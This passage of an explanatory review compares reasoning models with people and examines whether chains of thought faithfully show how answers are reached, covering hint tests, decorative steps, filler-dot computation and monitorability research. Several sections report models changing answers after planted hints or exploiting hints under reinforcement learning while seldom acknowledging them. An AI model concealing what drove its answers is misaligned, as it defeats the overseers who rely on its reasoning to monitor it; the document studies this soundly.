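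The 48 comparisons are 16 comparisons, each repeated at three effort settings that produced nearly the same output. Almost any method would produce some of these results, since adding three numbers takes more additions than adding two. The effect of a carry is more informative, because a carry wouldn't slow down a system that looked up stored sums. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more for a carry in digits, while the smaller GPT-OSS model didn't show the pattern as clearly. This resembles human behavior more closely than a match between averages does, although finding a significant effect in one format and not the other doesn't prove that the effects differ.

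Hu and Wang mainly wanted to know whether a model's match with people changes when the model uses more effort. It didn't, and they conclude that how a model distributes its effort is set during training. But the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning chains, and didn't change it at all in arithmetic. They acknowledge when describing their method that we can learn little from an unchanged match if the setting didn't change the model's effort. The same problem weakens Vankov's argument, since we wouldn't expect accuracy to fall if the model wrote about as much as before.

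Models don't always use more tokens on harder problems, either. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square the result, although the extra step would take a person more time.

### What copying leaves out

Companies often make a small reasoning model by distillation, which means training it to reproduce a large model's chains of thought. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether the small models also pick up the large models' match with people. (The first half of the title is a Chinese idiom about a man who tried to copy how the people of Handan walked and forgot how to walk.) They gave Hu and Wang's six tasks to six distilled models and six ordinary models of the same sizes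 and families.

| | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the model that supplied the chains | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary large model | 95.9% | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary smaller models | 85.7% | 0.53 |
| Six smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains | 90.0% | 0.34 |
| People | 85.5% | |

The distilled models gave more correct answers than their ordinary counterparts but matched people less well. A model can therefore produce chains of thought that look like DeepSeek-R1's without following the same pattern of effort.

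Hu and colleagues explain the loss by saying that the distilled models inflate everything they write by a fixed factor. They base this on the number of tokens per correct answer, which was about 2.44 times as high in the distilled models. But a fixed factor can't weaken the match, because

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C$$

If the distilled models had written 2.44 times as much about every problem, their correlation with people would still be 0.53, because multiplying every length by the same number doesn't change a correlation. They must have written too much about some problems and too little about others.

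Reinforcement learning seems to play a smaller role in producing the likeness than Hu and colleagues claim, since the ordinary models in their table come within about 0.1 of DeepSeek-R1.

### Oaks and palms

Time and tokens measure effort. Mistakes can reveal more about what a solver pays attention to, as the following two arguments show:

- All oaks are trees. Some trees lose their leaves in autumn. So some oaks lose their leaves in autumn.
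- All oaks are trees. Some trees are palms. So some oaks are palms.

The two arguments have the same form, and neither conclusion follows, because the trees in the second sentence needn't include any oaks. Most people see this at once in the argument about palms. They are more likely to accept the other argument because its conclusion happens to be true. Psychologists call this a content effect. A program that applied the rules of logic would reject both arguments equally often.

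Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models, like people, show content effects. They gave people and models three sets of logic problems, varying the content but not the structure. According to a caption in EurekAlert!'s *Reasoning test expamples*, both were generally more accurate when the content was realistic or agreed with what people believe than when it was arbitrary or contradicted those beliefs. That was good evidence that neither people nor the models of the time applied logical rules regardless of content.

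Human-like errors of this kind have become harder to find. The 2023 study *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* found that human-like intuitive errors appeared as OpenAI's models grew and then disappeared in ChatGPT. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 got all 32 syllogisms right, while people got 84.6% right. Because the models made no errors, their scores could not show a content effect, though harder syllogisms might still reveal one.

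*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* reports a similar divergence in judgments about causes. Suppose either rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet, and you find the lawn wet. If you then learn that the sprinkler was on, you should think rain less likely than before. People tend to adjust too little. Most of the models didn't share this bias and followed the stated causes more strictly, whereas people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. Allowing for them isn't always a mistake in real life, where descriptions are seldom complete.

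Thinking longer can also make people worse at certain tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested language models on six such tasks and found that a chain of thought hurt their performance on three. Knowing where deliberation harms people therefore helped only moderately to predict where it harms models.

On Arthur's short stories, people and models tended to fail on the same stories. People chose the right explanation 82.5% of the time for stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% for those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning about the stories, because a model that had memorised the answers would have got nearly all of them right. But people would score 50% by guessing, and if they do no better than that on a story about ordinary life, the story may be ambiguous or the official answer doubtful. A flawed story would cause both people and models to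 fail even if they reason differently. Judging by the averages, DeepSeek-R1 got only about 17 of the 160 stories wrong, so somebody could check them by hand.

### When is a human answer wrong?

People often infer more than a sentence strictly says. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four languages, using sentences containing "if". In one example, Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50 euros, and the lawn has not been mowed. Strictly, nobody can tell whether Paul got the money, since he might have earned it by washing the car. Yet over 88% of people's answers to such questions were "no", because people take Mary to mean "only if". They don't read every "if" this way. In another example, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry, but 57%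 of the answers were that the pizza is there anyway.

Few of the 25 models switched between readings like this. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the strict logical meaning, and eight treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer to 97% of the questions like the one about the lawn but only 17% of those like the one about the pizza. Morosi and colleagues count the strict readings as failures. Those readings differ from people's, but they are the safer answers in logic.

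Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, come to a very different conclusion about how alike people and models are. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday stories with a choice of two endings. In one story, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often chose warmer. Small changes in wording made a large difference. 79% of people chose colder when the story was about coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew.

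People got 71% of the answers right. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, got 61% and did worse on the same kinds of story. Across 22 groups of stories, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. A second group of volunteers, who saw the same story twice, tended to repeat their mistakes and even defend them in writing, so inattention doesn't explain people's errors.

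Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both match patterns in everyday reasoning. A structured understanding of stoves and soup should apply equally to stew, whereas a system that responds to the whole scene will be swayed by details. If such slips show that models don't really reason, they show the same about people. (The riddles described earlier, on which people and models tended to make opposite mistakes, are a warning against generalising from this.)

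They then looked for the source of the likeness in the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. For each story, they made variants that changed either an essential detail, such as replacing "north" with "south", or an irrelevant one, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They replaced a head's activity on the original story with its activity on a variant and measured how far the model's answer shifted. In this way they identified which heads responded more to the essential, abstract relation and which to the incidental content. When they switched off the content heads in Gemma-4-12b, its match with people fell sharply. Switching off the relation heads did less damage than switching off heads at random.

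The experiment is good evidence that Gemma's human-like pattern of answers depends on its sensitivity to content, but weaker evidence about people, because nobody examined their brains. Switching off the content heads also made the model less accurate, so general damage may explain part of its lost resemblance to people. The resemblance is also weaker in more accurate models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, well above people, and both were worse at predicting people's errors. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models still match patterns, but better ones. They could not examine the models to find out.

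People also may not have been wrong about the stew. A storyteller who mentions a stove usually has a reason, so a reader may well assume that Ali is cooking. When fewer than 1% of people choose the official answer, the rest probably share a reading of the story that the researchers didn't intend. Morosi and colleagues gave people credit for this kind of inference, while Studdiford and Lupyan marked them down for it. Both groups agree that people reason with more than the words in front of them, but they disagree about whether that counts as an error, and so about which models look human.

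### Four buttons

People and models can also get the same score while making different mistakes. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion. The game has four buttons, and each press produces a red or green light. One button gives red 90% of the time, and the other three give red half the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then must name the button that favors red. In each round, some buttons may be blocked.

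At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the special one. Suppose you press A and get red. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is A becomes

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 37.5\%$$

A second red raises it to about 52%, while a green on the first press would have lowered it to about 6%. The best strategy is to press the most likely available button each time and name the most likely button at the end. This strategy wins 67.8% of the time.

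Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61%, and the best model did about as well. To find out where players fell short, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal player would have won with the evidence each player had collected. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion. Reasoning models at their high effort setting lost 5.1 points on the buttons and 2.9 on the conclusion. Subtracting either pair of losses from the baseline of 67.8% leaves about 60%, so the scores alone don't show this difference.

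More reasoning helped the models mostly with conclusions, where they lost 10.9 fewer points at high effort than at low effort, compared with 3.0 fewer on choosing buttons. The models did reason about the buttons, since one model examined wrote more tokens when choosing a button than when naming the answer. It apparently identified the most likely button but didn't press it often enough.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. People played on a screen that wouldn't let them press a blocked button, while models played in text and sometimes wasted a turn trying to press one. People also played in a live competition, which may have made them unusually careful.

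### Did the models learn it from us?

Jake Russin's concern that models may merely imitate people applies to effort as well as mistakes. People write longer solutions to harder problems, so a model could learn from them how much to write about each kind of problem without sharing whatever makes it hard for people. Models and people could also put more effort into the same problems because those problems need more steps.

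Ordinary models match the time people take on problems nearly as well as DeepSeek-R1 does, so most of the similarity in effort doesn't depend on the extra training that reasoning models receive. It could come from the human text that all these models were trained on or from demands that the problems place on any solver.

Shared errors are easier to trace to human text, which is full of people's mistakes and assumptions. Loo and colleagues made a model's errors more human by training it directly on people's answers. But training on human data doesn't always make models behave like people. Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a family of models that other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. These models did little better than chance at the button game, and their strategy was far from people's. Training that rewards correct answers should also make models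 less like people on questions that people tend to get wrong, which fits the weaker match between people and the most accurate models.

A model trained without any human writing could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a small one on artificial sums, reward it only for correct answers and set no limit on the length of its working. If it wrote more when a sum needed a carry, human examples couldn't be the reason. If it didn't, but a second model began to do so after training on people's worked solutions, the second model would have learned that part of the likeness from people.

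## Does the chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

Timing and mistakes are indirect clues to how a model solves a problem. A chain of thought seems more direct because it looks like a record of the model's solution, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

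These researchers assume that the chain is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. An unfaithful chain can still be a good argument and help the model get the answer right.

### Three claims about the same text

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and sells 6 eggs, and a model correctly answers that 30 are left. Someone reading the model's text might claim that it is a valid argument for the answer, that it caused the answer, or that it reports how the model computed the answer. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false:

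| What the model does | Valid argument? | Causes the answer? | Reports the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the answer from training, but writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30" | Yes | No | No |
| Writes a row of dots, without which it would have answered 42 | No | Yes | No |
| Recalls the answer, gives it, and then writes "I recognised this problem" | No | No | Yes |

The working with the eggs is correct, but the model would have answered 30 without it. Dots contain no argument for the answer and no account of how the model reached it, though they can give a model extra passes in which to compute. The remark about recognising the problem is accurate, but it comes too late to affect the answer and doesn't prove that 30 is right.

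A reader can check whether the argument in a chain of thought is valid. To test whether the text causes the answer, researchers have to edit it and see whether the answer changes. They would need to know the model's computation from another source to judge whether the text describes it accurately. Most experiments therefore test something narrower, such as whether the chain of thought includes a mention of a hint that changed the answer.

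*State over Tokens* (2025) draws a related distinction between what the tokens do in the computation and what they mean in English. The tokens can carry results from one pass to the next even if a reader would misunderstand them. In arithmetic tests reported in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains made little difference to accuracy. In multiplication, the researchers could also replace entire numbers with single invented tokens, which no reader could have followed. This worked less well on problems with larger numbers.

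### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Researchers first ask the question without the hint, and the model might answer C. They then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they assume that the hint influenced it, and they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. The score is

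$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the chain acknowledges}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

If the hint changes 20 answers and the chain acknowledges it in 14 of those cases, the rate is 70%.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, but they mentioned this in their chains less than 2% of the time.

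Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chains acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
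| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag next to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and that the model may have changed since then. His main scoring method used another language model as a judge. A second method, which searched for keywords first, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same chains. A single percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hint's wording and the scoring rules.

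The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer. An unsure model may change its answer for other reasons, and with four options, about a third of those changes would land on the hinted answer by chance. In those cases, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint hasn't left anything out.

A hint's correctness can also affect whether a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the working.

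### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. A model performs a vast number of operations at once, so a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of them out. Leaving out the hint doesn't show that the rest of the text is false.

One study gave hints to three small models. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the resulting chains were unfaithful. The study then ran other tests on those chains, including one that replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the chains in many of the experiments, and for as many as 60% in one. These chains had some effect on the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

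Zaman and Srivastava also traced how the hint affected the answer and found that part of its influence passed through chains that never mentioned it. For example, a model might read that a professor favours B, write an argument for B on other grounds, and answer B because of that argument. The chain causes the answer but doesn't explain why the model argued for B. A user would probably want to know that, so calling the chain "incomplete" may understate the problem.

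They also gave each model many attempts at the same question. With the hint about the professor, Google's Gemma-3-4B had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that many of the omissions came from compression. But suppose that each attempt has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 does so is

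$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A user usually reads one chain, not 16, and would miss the hint in most cases. The models almost never mentioned two other kinds of hint, even with more attempts.

### Clues that take some working out

A model can use a hint like "the answer is B" in a single pass, without needing to write anything about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suspected that this was why so many chains of thought left the hint out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) describes a version of the test in which the hints were often harder to use. The researchers chose mathematics questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, with whole-number answers that are hard to guess. They then added a hint, such as an email saying that the answer is 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. If the model now got the answer right,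 it had almost certainly used the hint.

METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it either admitted to using a clue or showed every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7 to get 23. This chain passes because it contains the steps, even though the model made up the dream. METR examined 21,272 attempts with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, and found only three chains that plausibly failed this standard.

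They also had OpenAI's o3 read the chains without seeing the clues and judge whether the model had solved the problem itself or used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the solutions the model had reached without one. It did nearly as well when the clues were easy, because a chain that jumps to the right answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious even if it doesn't mention a clue.

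These results are good evidence that a chain contains the steps a model can't do without, but weaker evidence that it explains why the model took those steps. When METR applied Anthropic's standard, which required the chain to mention the clue, the models often failed even on complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues at all, and that prompt may have made the models more open about doing so.

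### Changing the steps

Other experiments test whether the written steps affect the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, scored each step in a chain separately. They stopped the model right after a step, made it answer at once, and noted the probability it gave to the answer it had reached at the end of the full chain. They then slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured the probability again. Because earlier steps may already contain the same information, they repeated the comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. The score is the average of the two differences:

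$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{changed}}\big| + \big|q_{\text{original}} - q_{\text{changed}}\big|\Big)$$

$p$ is the probability with the earlier steps intact, and $q$ is the probability with them changed. If changing the step lowers $p$ from 0.95 to 0.94 and $q$ from 0.60 to 0.10, the score is 0.255, so the step gets credit even though the model could have reached the answer without it.

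On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These steps, which Zhao and colleagues call "decorative", include calculations and passages in which the model seems to check its own work. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from the rest, its accuracy barely fell.

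However, a low score doesn't always mean that a step is decorative. Suppose the first of ten steps finds a number that all the later steps use. A model that has to answer right after that step may have almost no chance of reaching the final answer, whether the number is right or wrong. The step would score close to zero even though the solution depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher.

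The result with half the steps deleted avoids this problem, but it shows only what the model needs to read the answer off a finished chain. The model may have needed more steps to write the chain, such as trying approaches that failed. Changing a single step can also lead us to underestimate its importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often recover the right answer from other steps, because chains repeat so much.

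Chains that continue after the model has settled on an answer are better evidence for decorative text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each answer was after every step. Models typically moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the end of the chain, often in a single step. Cutting the chain at that point shortened it by up to 55% with hardly any loss of accuracy.

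How early this happens depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mostly require recall, they could predict the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the text revealed it, and could cut up to 80% of the tokens, compared with up to 30% on difficult science questions. "Aha" moments and changes of direction occurred almost exclusively in chains where the internal activity showed a large shift between answers. This counts against the view that such phrases are only a habit from human writing, at least in these two models.

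### Does a planted mistake spread?

If a model relies on its chain of thought, altering a step should lead it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly. They changed one step, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K's school word problems, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge, and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

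The type of mistake differed between the tests, so Jia and Mu also compared similar mistakes on easy and hard tasks. Changed numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic, about 16 times as often as in the school problems. Jia and Mu conclude that a model can answer without relying on its chain when a problem is easy for it, but depends on the chain when the problem is hard. The pattern was weaker in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. That model more often answered correctly despite the mistakes.

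A model that answers correctly after a planted mistake may still have used the text. If it writes "wait, the problem says 2, not 7", it has used the text to find the mistake. A model may also get a hard problem wrong for reasons unrelated to the planted mistake. Jia and Mu found that wrong continuations reused words from the mistake more often than right ones did, which suggests the mistake usually had an effect. But when people checked one group of supposed cases of this from the hard tasks, they thought the model had ignored the mistake in 40% of them.

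Where the mistake appears also matters. Many chains end with a sentence such as "The answer is 30", and a model can copy that number without using the steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) warns that in experiments, this copying may look like evidence that the last steps contribute most to the answer. Its researchers therefore removed the final sentence from some chains and made only the final sentence wrong in others. Models don't always copy a stated answer, though. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), adding three sentences with a false answer for every appearance of the true one didn't change accuracy.

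### Dots instead of words

Dots didn't help the model that Wei and colleagues tested, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that dots can sometimes be enough. The researchers trained a tiny model, with 34 million parameters, to find three numbers in a list whose digits in each column add up to a number ending in zero, ignoring anything carried. For example, 10, 73 and 27 pass because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists that were too long for the model to solve at once, it reached 100% accuracy when it could write dots first.

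The dots help because the network computes at every position in the text. At each dot it can add up a different pair of numbers, and at the end it can check whether any pair has a matching third number. Dots can replace written steps only if the steps can be done in parallel, with none needing the result of another. The model learned to use the dots only after training on examples that divided the work in this way, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from them.

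Larger models no longer need the special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations, such as "if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" It solved 31% of them when it had to answer at once and 61% when meaningless text, such as dots, came between the question and the answer. Kimi K2.5 could write the filler itself. Its accuracy was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% when it counted to 25.

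A reader would learn nothing about the equations from a row of dots. But when the researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the dots with its activity from a similar problem, the answer changed in about a third of cases, sometimes to the other problem's answer. So models can do several steps of a calculation without writing them down. However, the equations had only a few steps, and the gain levelled off and then shrank when the filler got very long.

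### Problems that are too long for one pass

Dots can't replace every chain of thought, for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model is given a row of five cups of different colours and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, and has to work out where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to follow the instructions in order, because the effect of each one depends on where the cups already are. But a network has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can perform only a fixed number of operations one after another, however long the list is. If the model writes down the arrangement after every instruction, it can start the next pass from there.

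He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this into a theorem. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation with a fixed number of successive operations could reach. Running a network a fixed number of times is still a computation of this kind. If you replace the chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question, then for every model

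$$\text{accuracy without the chain} \le \text{ceiling}$$

The researchers think that without a chain of thought, a model can do no better than guess on long lists of rearrangements like the ones with the cups. Small models trained to write down each arrangement solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the chains, accuracy fell to chance.

No one knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics, but when He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models on the AIME and a set of 500 problems from MATH, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This fits the finding that models can lose half their steps, because the remaining half may still contain the results needed for the answer. Shuffling the sentences didn't lower accuracy either, whereas shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. *Rethinking Dense Sequential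 Chains* likewise found that shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The order of the steps still matters when the model writes the chain, despite the shuffling result. He and colleagues prove that a single pass must be enough to get the answer from the finished chain, because the model has only one pass left when the chain ends. Once the chain contains the arrangement after the last instruction, the model only has to find it, but the model had to work through the earlier arrangements before it could write that one.

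The theorem requires the chain to carry information, but not in a form that people can read, so a model could in principle use a private code. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore measures the longest sequential computation that a network can do without any readable intermediate step. It calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, but does not measure how much of this hidden computation they actually do.

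In practice, the chains of leading models are mostly readable on hard problems. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model rate whether a person could follow each chain and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on both. These ratings mainly measure whether the text is a complete argument, so a chain could get full marks even if the model had found the answer another way. The theorem makes this less likely for problems that need many successive steps.

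### Mazes with the wrong working

Because nobody can check every step of a long chain of thought in English against an agreed standard, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mazes, where a program could check the steps. Kambhampati and colleagues cite these experiments, reported in *Beyond Semantics*, to argue against the word "reasoning".

Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the task was to find a path from the start to the goal. The steps came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* gives each cell the score

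$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of moves it took to reach the cell, and $h$ is the number of moves from there to the goal if there were no walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest score next. For instance, a cell that is 4 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 4 + 5 = 9. The models learned to write out every cell that A\* considers or explores, followed by the path. A program then checked whether each step followed the algorithm.

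The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with the correct steps. They trained a second on the same mazes and correct paths, but with steps from other mazes, and a third on the paths without any steps. They then trained some of the models further by rewarding correct paths.

| Steps in the training examples | Correct paths | Correct paths with valid steps | Correct paths after reward training |
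|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | | |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% |

The model trained on wrong steps never wrote a valid sequence, yet it found slightly more correct paths than the model trained on correct steps. The gap was much larger on a more open type of maze, at 89.1% against 56.2%. On these mazes, reward training made the model trained on correct steps better at finding paths but worse at following the algorithm. The share of its correct paths that came with valid steps fell from 81% to 43%. One might expect this if the reward depends only on the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains.

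Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of the intermediate text doesn't come from its meaning. For these models, that is hard to dispute. But the experiment compares different ways of training a model, and doesn't show that the model trained on correct steps ignores them. On familiar mazes, almost all of that model's correct paths came with valid steps, but on mazes harder than those it had trained on, only about half did. The model trained on wrong steps may also have used the extra tokens as other models use dots, in which case it was computing something that its text didn't reveal.

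These results may not carry over to large reasoning models. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and were trained on only one kind of problem, with no natural language. One of them was trained on half a million examples in which the steps had nothing to do with the maze. A large model is trained on human writing, in which the steps usually bear on the answer, and it then has to solve problems too varied for a single shortcut. The researchers report largely similar results when they further trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to models trained from scratch. But that model is still small, and the task was the same. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that findings from small models may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

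### What outsiders can't test

It is hard to find out whether they do apply, because the leading companies show only summaries of their models' chains of thought. Outside researchers can't change a step in a chain they never see. They can still plant a hint and read the summary, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

Young's experiment suggests how much readers can miss when they see only the final answer. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked what influenced them.

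The companies can run such tests themselves. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces a set of them and reports that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. The text can be useful in this way even if it leaves out a good deal of how the model reached its answer.

### People who can't explain themselves

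People also give mistaken accounts of their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

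Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment that closely resembles a hint test. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When people were stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging, as if by accident. Many soon tied a weight to one cord, swung it and caught it while holding the other. Fewer than a third said the swinging cord had given them the idea. One participant, a psychologist, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees.

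Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their own behaviour as they would a stranger's, by finding a plausible reason for it. A model that has learned from human explanations could easily do something similar, like the one that wrongly said it had added 36 and 59 in columns. The shoppers explained their choice after making it, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so in that respect it is closer to a pupil's rough working. But even a pupil who writes down every intermediate result she needs can leave out that she copied the method from her neighbour.

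The people in Maier's experiment had still solved the problem by seeing that a cord could work as a pendulum, and they may have reasoned even though they didn't know where the idea came from. Similarly, a model may have reasoned even if its chain of thought is unfaithful. But the text is then poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. The model may have used a better method than the one it wrote, a worse one or none at all.

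A faithful explanation doesn't show that a model reasoned well, either. If a model writes "The professor says B, so I'll answer B", it may be accurately reporting that it used the professor's answer instead of working one out.

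## Can probes find reasoning steps inside a model?

If a chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer, it makes sense to look inside the model. Researchers can do this with any model they can download, because they can record every number it computes as it processes and generates text.

A network processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer turns the token's list of numbers, called an activation, into a new one, partly by drawing on the activations of earlier tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell what the numbers stand for just by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from an activation.

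### A probe for two numbers

The simplest kind is a linear probe:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list with one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. To get $w \cdot h$, you multiply each number in $h$ by its weight and add up the results. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1.

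Take the shop that has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and sells 6 eggs. Has the model worked out yet that there were 36 to begin with? Researchers would collect activations from many such problems, label each one "yes" or "no", and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ was usually high for "yes" and low for "no". They would then test the probe on new problems. The language model itself doesn't change. If activations had only two numbers, the training might arrive at $w = (4, -2)$ and $b = -1$:

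| Activation $h$ | $w \cdot h + b$ | $p$ | Has the model computed the 36? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | 4.0 − 0.4 − 1 = 2.6 | 0.93 | Probably |
| (0.1, 0.6) | 0.4 − 1.2 − 1 = −1.8 | 0.14 | Probably not |

The information about "36" can be spread over the whole list, as long as a weighted sum recovers it, so neither number has to represent it alone.

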